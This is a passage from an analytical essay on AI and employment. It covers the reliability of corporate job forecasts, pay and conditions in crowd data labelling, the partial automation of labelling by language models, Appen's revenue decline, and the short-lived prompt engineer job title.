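The world totals are about 76 times the survey totals, which implies a workforce of more than 1.1 billion people. The method assumes that all their employers had the same plans as the 313 companies surveyed. But those companies were not a random sample. The Forum recruited them through its members and regional partners, and asked the partners to concentrate on leading firms, such as a country's 100 largest employers. Companies recruited this way may well have more ambitious plans for new technology than other large employers.

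The Forum's researchers warned readers to treat the estimates with caution, and presented them as one set among several. The World Economic Forum's press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), was more confident, and its full title includes the claim that the "robot revolution" would "still create 58 million net new jobs". The totals cover large firms worldwide in the report, but only large firms in the 20 economies that the survey analysed in the press release.

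Many of the "new roles" were also long-established occupations, such as general managers, sales and marketing professionals, and software developers. Customer service workers appear on the Forum's lists of both new and redundant roles, because companies in some industries expected demand for them to grow and companies in others expected it to fall. LinkedIn hiring data in the report gives some support to the second expectation. From 2013 to 2017, customer service representatives were among the fastest-declining occupations in five of eight industries.

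Not all of these jobs were created by AI. The companies also expected growth for other reasons, including mobile internet, cloud computing and the rise of middle classes in emerging economies. About half expected automation to shrink their full-time workforce by 2022, and 28 per cent expected it to expand their workforce.

Someone could have checked the forecast by asking the same companies in 2022 what had happened, but if anyone did, the results are not widely known. Checking it against national statistics would be very difficult because ordinary job turnover is so large. In the United States between 1977 and 2005, employers each year created new jobs equal to about 18 per cent of all jobs and eliminated about 16 per cent. The Forum's 133 million equals about 12 per cent of the implied workforce, spread over four years. Even a perfect count of jobs gained and lost would not show how many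 resulted from the changes the executives had in mind.

Those turnover figures come from the World Economic Forum's *Jobs of Tomorrow* (2020), a later report that combined the 133 million total with data from LinkedIn and Burning Glass to estimate that 96 fast-growing occupations would provide 6.1 million job opportunities between 2020 and 2022. Any error in the original total therefore passed into the new estimate. The report's text also gives these occupations' share of all job opportunities as 506 per 10,000 in 2020 and 611 in 2022, but its table gives 715 for 2022. The report listed medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recorded notes, among the fastest-growing occupations, although speech recognition was an obvious threat to them.

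*Jobs of Tomorrow* shows how small the AI share of the forecast was. Data and AI jobs made up 16 per cent of the 6.1 million openings it projected, or roughly a million worldwide over three years, while care work made up 37 per cent. Someone who read only the headline about 133 million jobs might have advised a displaced clerk to learn data science, although the same organisation projected more than twice as many openings in care.

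The 2018 report announced a rolling five-year outlook, with each edition looking further ahead. According to Axios, the next edition, published in October 2020, forecast that 97 million jobs would be created and 85 million displaced over the following five years. The expected net gain had fallen from 58 million to 12 million. The two forecasts cover different periods, and a pandemic began between them, so the new figures don't prove the old ones wrong. But a forecast is easy to forget when it is replaced two years before it falls due. Any edition that turns employers' expectations into a world total for 2030 will have the same problem unless someone follows up with the employers.

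### Errors of title, number and date

Forecasts of new work can go wrong in three ways, with different consequences for people who rely on them.

In an error of title, the task was real but employers called it something else or added it to an existing job, as with "empathy trainer." This does little harm to workers who learned the underlying skill, because they can look for the same work under another name. It is more serious for a college that has built a qualification around the title, or for an agency that matches unemployed people to vacancies by job name.

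Forecasting the wrong number of jobs can lead governments to spend too much or too little. Suppose a country has 1 per cent of the workforce covered by the Forum's estimates. On the 2018 figures, its labour ministry would expect 1.33 million new roles and 750,000 displaced ones, a surplus of 580,000. On the 2020 figures, the surplus would be 120,000. With the larger surplus, the ministry might reasonably decide that displaced workers mainly need training. With the smaller one, it might decide that many will also need income support, because they would be less likely to find a new job that matches their skills and location.

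Forecasts that get the date wrong are the most dangerous for displaced workers, who have to pay rent while they wait for new jobs. Gartner expected job gains to overtake losses in 2020. Someone who lost a job that year at 50 would be 58 by the revised date of 2028. Disruption can also come earlier than forecast. Fortune (2026) reported from a conference of business executives that Cognizant's researchers believed the disruption they had forecast for 2032 had already arrived. They put 30 per cent of jobs in the category facing "existential change", which is a judgement about what AI can do in a job, not a count of people who have lost one. Still, if losses come earlier than expected and gains come later, savings and benefits have to cover a longer gap.

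Precise forecasts are easier to prove wrong. Gartner's mistake is visible because it named a year, while Accenture gave no numbers or dates to check. Forecasters deserve some credit for being specific, and planners should not treat a vague forecast as more reliable.

### The case for the forecasters

Five years before ChatGPT, Accenture correctly predicted that people would be needed to teach language systems what humans mean and how to respond. The Forum's respondents expected demand for data scientists and machine-learning specialists to grow. Data scientists also scored highest among the technology jobs in Cognizant's index in 2019, and American employment estimates began counting them as a separate occupation in 2021. Forecasters did best with jobs that already existed and were growing, and planners can check forecasts about those jobs most easily.

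The forecasts' successes are limited evidence of foresight. A firm that imagines hundreds of jobs and publishes 42 will probably get some right by luck, and a prediction as broad as "training AI" is hard to get wrong.

The lists can be read more generously as thought exercises rather than predictions. Brown wrote that jobs of the future "have to be dreamed" before anyone can build them, and an invented title can help a manager notice work that nobody in the company is doing. For example, "algorithm bias auditor", another of Brown's ten, could prompt a bank to ask who checks its lending software for discrimination, even if the bank doesn't expect thousands of people to hold that title.

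This defence works for Accenture's categories and for much of what Cognizant published. It does not work for the claim that personnel departments would have to fill the 21 jobs by 2028, or for the totals from Gartner and the Forum, which are useful only if roughly right. A college could reasonably use Accenture's article to decide that its customer-service course should include judging a chatbot's replies. It would need other evidence, such as vacancies at local employers, to decide how many students to admit.

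## Routine data labelling, from crowd platforms to automated labelling

The "trainers" in Accenture's forecast were already at work when its article appeared in 2017. Researchers and companies had used crowd platforms since the late 2000s to prepare examples for AI systems to learn from. These websites divide a project into thousands of small tasks and offer them to people who have signed up. The best known, Amazon Mechanical Turk, opened in 2005. The computer scientists who built ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs first published in 2009, paid Mechanical Turk workers to confirm what each picture showed.

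Data labelling, or data annotation, was the first job that AI created in large numbers, and also the first that it has partly taken over.

### How people label data

A carmaker that wants software to recognise pedestrians might send hours of street video to a labelling company, which cuts the video into still images and writes instructions for awkward cases, such as a person half hidden behind a van. A worker draws a box around each pedestrian in an image and picks "pedestrian" from a menu. Some projects need an exact outline instead of a box, which takes much longer. In speech projects, workers transcribe a few seconds of audio at a time and mark when each speaker starts and stops. In text projects, they sort messages into categories such as "abusive" or "harmless".

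Labelling errors can make models less accurate, so companies check the work. They may give the same item to several people and accept the majority's answer, mix in test items with known answers, or pay experienced workers to review other people's labels.

Most platforms pay by the piece. *CrossNews-UA* (2025) used the crowd platform Toloka to recruit people to judge how similar two news stories were. Workers earned $0.20 for each accepted test assignment and then $0.26 for each pair of stories, or $0.15 if their answer failed the majority check but they had left a valid comment. The researchers set these rates with Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour in mind, and a worker needed more than four accepted pairs an hour to reach it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid people in the United States and Britain $12 an hour to sort quotations by theme. A gap that wide gives employers a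 strong reason to send routine labelling to poorer countries.

Piece rates also move risk from the employer to the worker. If an image is unusually crowded, the instructions are unclear or no tasks are available, the worker's hourly pay falls and the employer's cost per label stays the same.

### Pay and conditions

The International Labour Organization (ILO) carried out the best-known surveys of this workforce. *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (Berg and colleagues, 2018) reports on 3,500 people in 75 countries who worked on Mechanical Turk and four other platforms for very small tasks. Their tasks included labelling, transcription and answering surveys.

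According to Gizmodo, these workers averaged $4.43 an hour for paid time, but only $3.31 once the ILO included unpaid work such as searching for tasks and checking whether clients were honest. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020) puts the unpaid work at 20 minutes an hour, which would account for almost exactly this drop if it came on top of each paid hour. Average hourly earnings were $4.70 in North America, $2.22 in Asia and the Pacific, and $1.33 in Africa. About 88 per cent of workers wanted more work, on average 12 more hours a week.

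Differences in skill or task explain only part of the regional pay gap. The ILO's *The role of digital labour platforms in transforming the world of work* (2021) draws on surveys and interviews with 12,000 workers in 100 countries, including drivers and freelancers. The Star's *UN: Workers' rights under threat* (2021) reports that the ILO found platform workers in developing countries earned 60 per cent less than those in developed countries, after adjusting for basic characteristics and type of task.

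*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, brought this hidden workforce to wider public attention. Gray and Suri drew on surveys and on interviews with workers in India and the United States to argue that automation keeps leaving small tasks for people to do, and that each advance removes some of these tasks and creates others. If so, there will usually be some labelling work, but any particular labelling task may not last long.

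Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, rates platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. For its latest ratings of online work, Fairwork (2025) examined 16 platforms and surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries. Mechanical Turk scored 0, Remotasks, owned by the American company Scale AI, scored 2, and Appen, an Australian supplier of AI data, scored 3. Only four of the 16 platforms could show that most of their workers earned at least the local minimum wage, and these were freelance and translation platforms rather than labelling specialists. A low score can mean that Fairwork found no evidence of good practice, so it does not always prove bad practice. Scores for this kind of work have hardly changed since 2023. Of five such platforms in TRPlane's summary of that year's ratings, only Remotasks had improved by 2025, by one point.

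Some labellers are employees with a fixed wage. Fairwork (2025) separately assessed an Appen office in the Philippine province of Cavite that employed about 1,400 data workers, using 129 survey replies and 14 long interviews, all from volunteers. Workers received about $278 a month, and their basic daily rate was roughly 15 per cent above the regional minimum wage. One in five struggled to meet output and quality targets, and managers reprimanded those who missed them. Asked how often they worried about covering their living costs, 57 per cent answered "always" or "most of the time" and 5 per cent "never". One parent had concluded that the family needed a second job.

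A smaller survey of African data workers, mostly at outsourcing companies, gives a similar picture, though its percentages are rough because it had so few respondents. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), 72 per cent of those who stated their pay earned $500 a month or less, below Kenya's average of $590. Of 63 people who described their problems at work, about three-quarters mentioned contracts being ended suddenly.

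It is harder to find out how long people stay in labelling. A person can do the work for years while each project lasts only weeks or months. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who spoke to the news agency AFP, had labelled images since 2018 (*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, Dawn, 2025). Even a fixed-term contract may offer little protection. Condia reports an accusation that Sama, an outsourcing company with offices in Kenya, pressed workers to finish six-month projects in three months and left many unpaid for the remaining months.

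There is also no good evidence on how many labellers move on to better jobs. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries, told AFP that they were generally aged 18 to 30 and earned little for their level of education. Some of them might therefore qualify for the specialist work that another Scale AI subsidiary, Outlier, advertised at $30 to $50 an hour. Outlier asked for knowledge of subjects such as biology or coding, which labellers do not learn by drawing boxes.

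### How many people do it

Fairwork cites a World Bank estimate of between 154 million and 435 million online workers. The estimate includes translators, designers and programmers, and does not count labellers separately.

Labelling companies usually publish the number of people registered, which far exceeds the number who do much work. Appen has advertised a crowd of more than 1 million contractors since at least early 2024. Appen's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives payments to crowd workers and direct project staff as 59.7 per cent of revenue, or about $138 million, which is about $138 a year for each registered contractor. At the Philippine wage of $278 a month, the same money would pay for about 41,000 full-time jobs, and for fewer in richer countries. The estimate is crude, but tens of thousands of full-time jobs is a more realistic measure of Appen's workforce than a million.

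### Remotasks leaves Kenya

NTV Kenya's *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site* (2024) describes how Remotasks worked before it closed in Kenya. Users did tasks such as labelling media, and the platform paid for each accepted task in dollars through PayPal on Thursdays. It was popular with unemployed young people and people topping up low wages, according to Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (2024).

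In March 2024 some users received an email saying that Remotasks would stop operating in their location from 8 March. On 12 March, users who tried to open the site found a message that it had blocked them. Kenyans.co.ke's *Remotasks Website Suddenly Goes Offline Sparking Fears Among Kenyans* (2024) reported that thousands of young people depended on the platform. Remotasks also closed in Nigeria and Pakistan and stopped accepting new workers in several other countries, including Thailand. According to Jon Gold, a technology journalist, many workers learned of the closure only when they tried to log in. A company spokesperson blamed an administrative error for the poor communication and "enhanced security protocols" for the closures.

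Some workers also lost money they had already earned. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own industry, describes how the payment service AirTM froze workers' accounts over claims that they had improperly obtained funds from Remotasks. The money went back to Remotasks. Kanyugi, who had worked for the platform, told CBS News that it would close people's accounts the day before payday for supposed policy violations. The company said it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines.

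The company's explanation gives no indication that machines had taken over the Kenyan tasks. The work moved or stopped because an employer decided to leave, and the workers had no notice period, severance pay or local office to complain to. A labour ministry would struggle to find and help them because, unlike workers from a closed factory, they were not on any employer's payroll. Kanyugi became vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with about 800 members. By October 2025 the group was preparing a code of conduct for the platforms, and Kenya still had no law on data annotation.

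Workers can also suddenly lose access to a platform that stays open. In 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work*, a workers' group reported that at least dozens of people had lost access to Mechanical Turk, and that some had also lost access to their earnings.

### How models took over the labels

Labelling companies first used models to speed up human labellers. The software draws a rough box or writes a rough transcript, and a person corrects it. Appen's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes a speech-recognition engine for noisy English recordings that raised productivity by 37 per cent on the project where Appen tested it, enough to cut a 100-hour job to 73 hours. Appen also reported that other models it built to reduce human effort in transcription lowered its payments to crowd workers.

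A company can save more by showing people only the difficult items. A model labels every item and gives each label a confidence score. The company accepts the high-scoring labels and sends the rest to people, then uses their corrections to train the model further. This is a form of active learning, in which people label the items the model can learn most from. Suppose a model is confident about 80,000 of 100,000 images, so people see only 20,000. If these harder images take twice as long as the average, the hours of work fall by 60 per cent. Unless the company raises the piece rate, the remaining workers also earn half as much per hour. The company still needs to check some of the accepted labels, because a model can be confident and wrong.

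Earlier systems needed thousands of human labels before they could sort messages into categories, but a large language model can follow written instructions much like those given to human workers. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli tested this on 6,183 tweets and news articles. They found that, judged against trained annotators' labels, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers and cost roughly a thirtieth as much.

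That result came from a few kinds of text, mostly in English, and later research found problems. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reviews work that found that small changes to the instructions altered the labels, and that models relied on surface cues when a text required specialist knowledge or moral judgement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites research in which people still did better than models on sarcasm and subtle context.

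Two studies from autumn 2026 show how much models have since improved. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) took labelling tasks from 14 published papers and measured how often different labellers agreed. It did not assume that the human labels were correct, which avoids a weakness of the 2023 comparison. Agreement between models and the human coders closely followed agreement among the coders, and both fell when a task was ambiguous. The study also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States, who agreed with the human coders consistently less. However, each worker labelled only 20 texts, so they had little time to learn the task.

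*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested a subtler judgement. In 174 passages from the discussion site Reddit, 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models judged whether "they" meant one person or several. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5 per cent of the time. The majority vote of the human annotators was right 86.2 per cent of the time, and only one person, at 95.7 per cent, beat the model. Choosing the best configuration after the test somewhat overstates how well the models perform, but the same applies to choosing the best person. The comparison with the majority vote matters most because labelling projects have long relied on majority votes as a check.

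Human annotators still helped in the pronoun study, because their explanations of the cases they disagreed about exposed inconsistencies in the researchers' categories. The researchers therefore recommend human oversight instead of full replacement. That is good advice for research quality, but it implies far fewer jobs, because a few specialists can fix the categories and a model can then apply them to a million messages that once would have gone to a crowd.

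### Appen's revenue, 2019 to 2026

Revenue at Appen, a large supplier of human labels, rose from $373 million in 2019 to $413 million in 2020, according to the financial site Stockopedia. It peaked in 2021 and then fell by almost half.

| Year | Total revenue ($ million) | Of which China ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 447 | about 25 |
| 2022 | 389 | 34 |
| 2023 | 273 | n/a |
| 2024 | 234 | 59 |
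| 2025 | 231 | 103 |
| First half of 2026 | 120 | 76 |

The China division now includes Japan and Korea, so its early figures may be slightly low by comparison. Revenue from the rest of the business fell from about $355 million in 2022 to $128 million in 2025, a drop of almost two-thirds. Payments to crowd workers and project staff roughly halved between 2021 and 2025, from about $268 million to $138 million.

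The timing of the decline in the table doesn't fit well with automation as the cause. Appen's revenue fell 13 per cent in 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. Appen blamed weak demand for digital advertising, which had led large customers to cut projects. About three-quarters of its revenue that year came from testing models and judging relevance, such as whether a search result or advertisement suited a query, so much of the revenue it lost did not come from box-drawing or transcription.

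In January 2024 Appen lost its contract with Google, which had brought in $82.8 million in 2023, or 30 per cent of revenue. Appen's *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) states that the company had no prior knowledge of the decision, which followed a strategic review at Google. All the Google projects had to stop within two months. Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024) announced cuts worth $13.5 million a year and the eventual closure of two North American offices. Excluding Google, revenue grew 16 per cent in 2024, largely because of generative AI projects, according to Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025).

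The loss of Google's contract accounts for less than half of the fall between 2021 and 2025. Customers may also have automated the work, moved it to rival suppliers or brought it in-house, and Appen's accounts don't separate these causes. The studies of text labelling suggest that automation was probably one of the causes after 2023. Dependence on a few customers was as dangerous for workers as automation. Appen (2026) reported in August that its five largest customers still brought in 67.9 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026.

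### Where demand has grown

Appen has begun to grow again. Its *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) forecast revenue of $270 million to $300 million for 2026, and revenue in the first half was 17.5 per cent higher than a year earlier. All the growth came from China, where revenue rose 80 per cent, while the rest of the business shrank by 27 per cent. Appen attributes the Chinese growth to generative AI projects, including work for Chinese technology companies that are expanding abroad and plausibly need examples in many languages.

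Appen spent only part of its extra revenue on crowd workers. Compared with the first half of 2025, it spent 6 per cent more on crowd services and 66 per cent more on employees assigned to projects. Almost three-quarters of the increase in spending on labelling workers went to employees. The people it hired may have steadier work, but there is no sign that crowd workers in Kenya or Venezuela moved into those jobs.

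Video and robotics are also possible sources of demand for labelling. Robots that handle objects need examples of how people move and grip, which are far scarcer than examples of written text. Appen's Chinese division released a labelling platform for robotics in 2025, along with one for healthcare and a tool that collects examples of people using computer programs. These products suggest that Appen expects customers, but it doesn't publish how much robotics work it sells.

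The case for human labelling is stronger in languages with little digital text. *CrossNews-UA* still used paid workers to compare Ukrainian news stories in 2025, and researchers in the Bangla study were still asking in 2026 whether models could replace people in a language with more than 200 million speakers. But demand for this work may not last either, because each set of human labels makes it easier to build a model that can handle the language.

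Forecasts of the whole market deserve caution. In its 2022 report, Appen quoted an estimate of about $5 billion for global data labelling that year, rising to more than $19 billion by 2027. AFP later quoted another firm's estimate of $3.8 billion for 2024, rising to more than $17 billion within five years. The second estimate starts lower, despite being for two years later, and again predicts rapid growth over the next five years, though the firms may define the market differently.

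Routine labelling was unusually easy for displaced workers to enter. By 2022 Appen had cut the time it took to bring in a crowd worker from 50 hours to 10, and could process 38,000 applications a day. Low barriers also meant heavy competition and low pay. North American workers in the ILO's survey averaged $4.70 an hour, well below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, so a laid-off typist could hardly live on the earnings. As machines have taken over routine tasks, Appen has begun recruiting for more demanding ones. Its Chinese division now has a separate platform for experts, which uses AI software to interview applicants.

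## The prompt engineer, 2023 to 2026

Routine labelling was open to almost anyone but paid little. In early 2023 newspapers began to describe another AI job, prompt engineer, that seemed just as open and paid more than $300,000 a year. It became the best known of the new AI job titles, but by spring 2025 business writers were calling it obsolete. Employers had probably never advertised many of these jobs.

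### One advert and many headlines

Albert Phelps joined Accenture as a prompt engineer in October 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *Q&A with Albert Phelps* (2023), but the public heard of the job title only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In January 2023, eFinancialCareers (2023) reported that Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, was advertising for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at $250,000 to $335,000 a year. In February, the Washington Post ran a story about "AI whisperers" with "No coding required" in its headline, according to a blog post by Willison (2023), a programmer quoted in the story.

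Much of what the public knew about prompt engineers' pay came from one Anthropic job advert, which journalists cited repeatedly. *Someone with a 'hacker spirit' can earn over $300,000* (Thier, 2023) gave its salary range as $175,000 to $335,000. The Los Angeles Times put the top figure in its headline, *$335,000 pay offered for 'AI whisperer' jobs in red-hot market* (2023). The vacancy had been open for months by the end of July, according to SiliconANGLE's *It won't be long before we are all chatbot prompt engineers* (2023).

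Other employers also recruited prompt engineers, including Boston Children's Hospital and the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, according to the Los Angeles Times. Fortune (2023) found contract work at $200 an hour. But a British recruiter told the Los Angeles Times that salaries started at £40,000, about $49,000, and the best-paid posts often went to people who had doctorates or had founded AI companies. On the freelance site Fiverr, prompt writers offered their services from $5 a job.

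The claim that applicants needed no coding was also misleading. In January Anthropic wanted people who could write small programs in Python. In another version of the advert, titled *Prompt Engineer & Librarian*, it offered up to $375,000 but asked for "a firm grasp" of Python and three to five years of relevant experience. Phelps had a history degree, which made the job sound open to anyone, but had also advised banks on risk and regulation before joining Accenture.

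Excitement about prompt engineering soon became part of broader job forecasts. In March 2023, the World Economic Forum's *3 new and emerging jobs you can get hired for this year* (2023) presented the AI prompt engineer alongside the Forum's 2020 estimate that 97 million new jobs would emerge by 2025. The handful of vacancies for prompt engineers made that estimate more concrete but no more likely to be right.

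### What prompt engineers did

Early language models could give very different answers to instructions that differed by a few words. A prompt engineer's task was to find wording that worked reliably. For example, an insurer might want a model to summarise customers' letters. The engineer writes an instruction, runs it on 50 old letters and compares the results with summaries that the claims staff consider correct. If the model invents a policy number in six of them, the engineer adds a rule or an example and runs all 50 again, because fixing one fault can cause another. The engineer saves each version with its results, so the team can return to an earlier one, and repeats the tests whenever the supplier replaces the model.

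Phelps described a typical day as writing five prompts, which took about 50 exchanges with ChatGPT, and saving the finished prompts for clients to reuse. Anthropic wanted its recruit to build a searchable library of prompts, write tutorials and advise large customers. Some posts were closer to research. *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025) cites a July 2024 advert from Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The advert offered £65,000 to £135,000 to a senior prompt engineer who could draw out everything a system was capable of.

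Vu and Oppenlaender extracted the skills listed in 72 prompt engineer adverts in April 2025. The most common technical skill was prompt engineering, with 47 mentions, followed by Python with 33. Employers also often asked for teamwork and clear communication. This suggests that many of the jobs combined software work with explaining it to colleagues and clients.

### Searches and vacancies

The figures journalists quote most often come from the job site Indeed and count searches by job seekers. *Prompt Engineering Jobs Are Obsolete in 2025* (Morgan, 2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that American searches for prompt engineering jobs rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million in April, and later settled at 20 to 30 per million.

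Even at the peak, only about one search in 7,000 was for this work. The later share was still at least ten times that of January 2023, so some interest remained. Searches don't measure hiring, however, and Indeed's staff gave few numbers on it. Its vice president of AI called postings for the role minimal, and its economist Allison Shrivastava told TechSpot that employers rarely used prompt engineer as an official title.

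In July 2023, three months after searches peaked, SiliconANGLE's reporter found only 13 openings for prompt engineers on Indeed and 282 on LinkedIn, where a single recruiting firm had posted most of them. A McKinsey survey from the same year appears to contradict these low counts, since it found that 7 per cent of organisations that had adopted AI had hired prompt engineers. Some respondents may have counted freelancers, or existing staff who had taken on the work. The survey also counted organisations, so it doesn't show how many people were hired.

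The most careful count is Vu and Oppenlaender's. On 7 April 2025 they collected LinkedIn adverts from 60 countries that rank highly for technological expertise, searching for five exact job titles: prompt engineer, data scientist, data engineer, data analyst and machine learning engineer. After removing duplicates they had 20,662 adverts, of which 72 were for prompt engineers. (Their figures for the separate roles add up to 22,608, but the share is about a third of one per cent either way.)

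That is a share of vacancies in five data and AI roles, and the share of all vacancies would be far smaller. The search also missed employers who wanted the same work under another title. For example, Vu and Oppenlaender left out "AI engineer" because companies had used it for several different jobs. A one-day count cannot show whether vacancies were rising or falling.

Vu and Oppenlaender argue that April 2025 was about the most favorable time for the job title "prompt engineer". Many professionals were using language models daily, and people still wrote most prompts by hand. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, reached mainstream use only late that year. If employers did not want prompt specialists in April, they were unlikely to want them once agents could write prompts.

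This is a good argument about need, but enthusiasm had peaked two years earlier and models had already become easier to instruct. There may have been more vacancies in 2023 or 2024. LinkedIn had 282 openings in July 2023, but most came from one recruiter, while Vu and Oppenlaender removed repeated adverts, which cut their whole collection by more than a third. The two counts were made too differently to show a decline.

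### Microsoft's survey of planned roles

Writers who declared the job dead in 2025 often cited a survey for Microsoft, in which a research firm questioned 31,000 desk workers in 31 countries between 6 February and 24 March that year. Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* and Morgan both report that prompt engineer ranked second from last among the new roles companies were considering for the next 12 to 18 months.

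Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) does not include that ranking. It lists only the ten most popular roles, and prompt engineer is not among them. A reader who had checked the research for a master's thesis commented under Morgan's article that they could not find the ranking. Microsoft may have given journalists a longer list.

A rank is hard to interpret without a percentage. The ten leading roles were almost level, from AI trainer at 32 per cent to chief AI officer at 27 per cent, so a role near the bottom of the list might have been far behind them or only slightly behind. Microsoft gives these shares in a passage on the plans of company leaders, 9,037 of whom took part, so they probably reflect fewer people's answers than the 31,000 cited in headlines. The question also asked about "new roles or responsibilities", so some answers may refer to new duties for existing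 staff rather than new posts. The survey is reasonable evidence that few managers saw prompt engineers as a priority in early 2025, but it cannot show a decline because it covers only one moment.

### Growth without a base

In June 2025, a month after Fore called the title obsolete, the design-software company Autodesk listed prompt engineer among the fastest-growing AI jobs. Autodesk's press release (2025) gives two growth rates for the title, 135.8 per cent in its opening summary and 95.5 per cent in its list of the top ten. The full report (Autodesk, 2025) gives the lower figure.

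Autodesk did not publish the number of prompt engineer adverts in either document. The analysts examined 1.488 million job listings from May 2024 to April 2025 in industries such as construction, manufacturing and media, but that total covers jobs of every kind. If there had been 20 prompt engineer adverts the year before, a rise to 39 would be growth of 95 per cent and a rise to 47 would be growth of 135 per cent, so the gap between the two published rates could be eight adverts.

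Autodesk's *AI Jobs Report 2026* (2026) no longer lists prompt engineer among the ten fastest-growing AI titles across these industries. The tenth title grew 49 per cent, so prompt engineer adverts either grew more slowly or fell. In marketing and advertising they rose 29 per cent in the year to April 2026, after rising 89.1 per cent the year before. Employers in that industry were therefore posting about 244 prompt engineer adverts for every 100 two years earlier, though nobody has published the actual number.

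Rawat found that prompt engineers had formed a stable group of adverts by early 2025, but even a very small occupation can form such a group, because Rawat's method needs only 30 similar adverts in a quarter. The 72 that Vu and Oppenlaender found in one day would be more than enough.

Reliable counts for 2026 are hard to find. Recrew's *Recruiting Prompt Engineers in 2026* (2026), a recruiter's blog post, puts adverts for the title about 40 per cent below a peak in 2023. The AI Market Pulse, a job-data site, puts them 23 per cent below a peak in the third quarter of 2024. Both show a fall, which fits Autodesk's slower growth, but neither figure is reliable enough to plan with.

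### Where the tasks went

The work of testing prompts continued under other job titles. Recrew describes people who define what a correct output must contain, connect models to other software and build automatic tests that catch faulty prompts. Much of this resembles what Anthropic wanted in 2023.

"AI engineer" is the most obvious successor to the prompt engineer, since it topped LinkedIn's 2026 list of growing jobs, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title*. But Dutch employers were already advertising for AI engineers in 2018, so it was an existing job that gained new tasks. The evidence that it took over prompt work in particular is mostly the opinion of recruiters and trade journalists, and Vu and Oppenlaender state that their data cannot settle whether it did.

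"Context engineer" has less support as a job title. PYMNTS treats context engineering, the work of choosing the data, instructions, memory and tools that a model receives, as a real discipline, but the title appears in none of Autodesk's 2026 lists of fast-growing jobs. Others named different successors to the prompt engineer. Shrivastava pointed to machine learning engineers and automation architects. People Matters' *Why the 'prompt artist' profession is not as long-lived* chose the AI solutions architect, a title that Rawat had traced mainly to one cloud company in 2023.

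The evidence is firmer for the skill than for any successor title. In Vu and Oppenlaender's data, adverts for the four established roles mention prompt engineering 285 times and adverts for prompt engineers mention it 47 times, so about six in seven mentions were in adverts for other jobs. Even so, the skill appeared in at most about one in 70 adverts for the established roles. In the United States, postings that listed prompt engineering as a skill rose from 1,400 in 2023 to nearly 6,300 in 2024, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025).

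Vu and Oppenlaender doubt that any of the four roles simply absorbed prompt engineering, because the prompt engineer adverts asked for a different mix of skills. But those adverts came only from employers who still used the title. An employer who had given the work to a data scientist would have advertised for a data scientist, and would appear among the 285.

### Three explanations

Writers usually give one of three reasons why the title did not last. All three are plausible, but they imply different patterns of hiring.

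The most common explanation for the scarcity of prompt engineering jobs is that models came to need less careful wording. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2022 that nobody would be doing prompt engineering in five years. In July 2023 the computer scientist Hany Farid told SiliconANGLE that prompt engineering consisted of working around quirks that would vanish as the systems improved. *AI Just Took Over the Hottest Job…in AI* (Davis, 2025) reports that Jared Spataro, a marketing chief at Microsoft, made a similar point to the Wall Street Journal in 2025. If this were the main cause, employers should have hired many specialists while models were difficult to use, then stopped, and lost interest in the skill in other jobs too. But vacancies were already scarce in July 2023, and requests for the skill more than quadrupled the next year, while models were improving.

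A second explanation is that software began writing the prompts. Google DeepMind's method, Optimization by PROmpting, gives a language model a list of earlier prompts and their scores on a set of test questions, then instructs it to write better ones. The software scores the new prompts on the same questions, adds them to the list and repeats the process. The resulting prompts have outperformed those written by human experts. Methods like this can replace most of the trial and error that filled Phelps's day, but people still have to choose the test questions and decide what counts as a good answer.

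Tools that write prompts existed by July 2023, when SiliconANGLE mentioned an open-source one. But agents that routinely write and refine their own prompts became common only in late 2025, months after Vu and Oppenlaender had found just 72 adverts for prompt engineers. Automation is therefore a poor explanation for why the title was rare in the first place, but a better reason to expect it to stay rare.

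The remaining explanation is that other workers learned the skill. The online electronics retailer Newegg had no prompt engineers in 2023 and relied on its software engineers, who learned by trial and error. The American insurer Nationwide trained its whole workforce, and its chief technology officer called prompting "a capability within a job title". OpenAI offered free lessons. If this explanation is right, we would expect few specialist vacancies from the start and growing demand for the skill in other jobs, and both happened.

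The spread of the skill is therefore the best supported of the three, although better models helped, since ordinary staff could hardly have learned so fast if every prompt had still needed an expert. The case is not conclusive, because some employers may have added "prompt engineering" to adverts as a fashionable keyword. Hiring was also weak in general, and Korn Ferry noted that companies were cutting back on all kinds of new roles at the time.

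### The skill without the title

Defenders of prompt engineering, such as Recrew, reply that the skill kept its value and only the job title faded. Shrivastava dismissed the title but still recommended learning the skill. Vu and Oppenlaender add that people still have to specify goals, judge a model's output and explain it to others, even when an agent writes the prompts.

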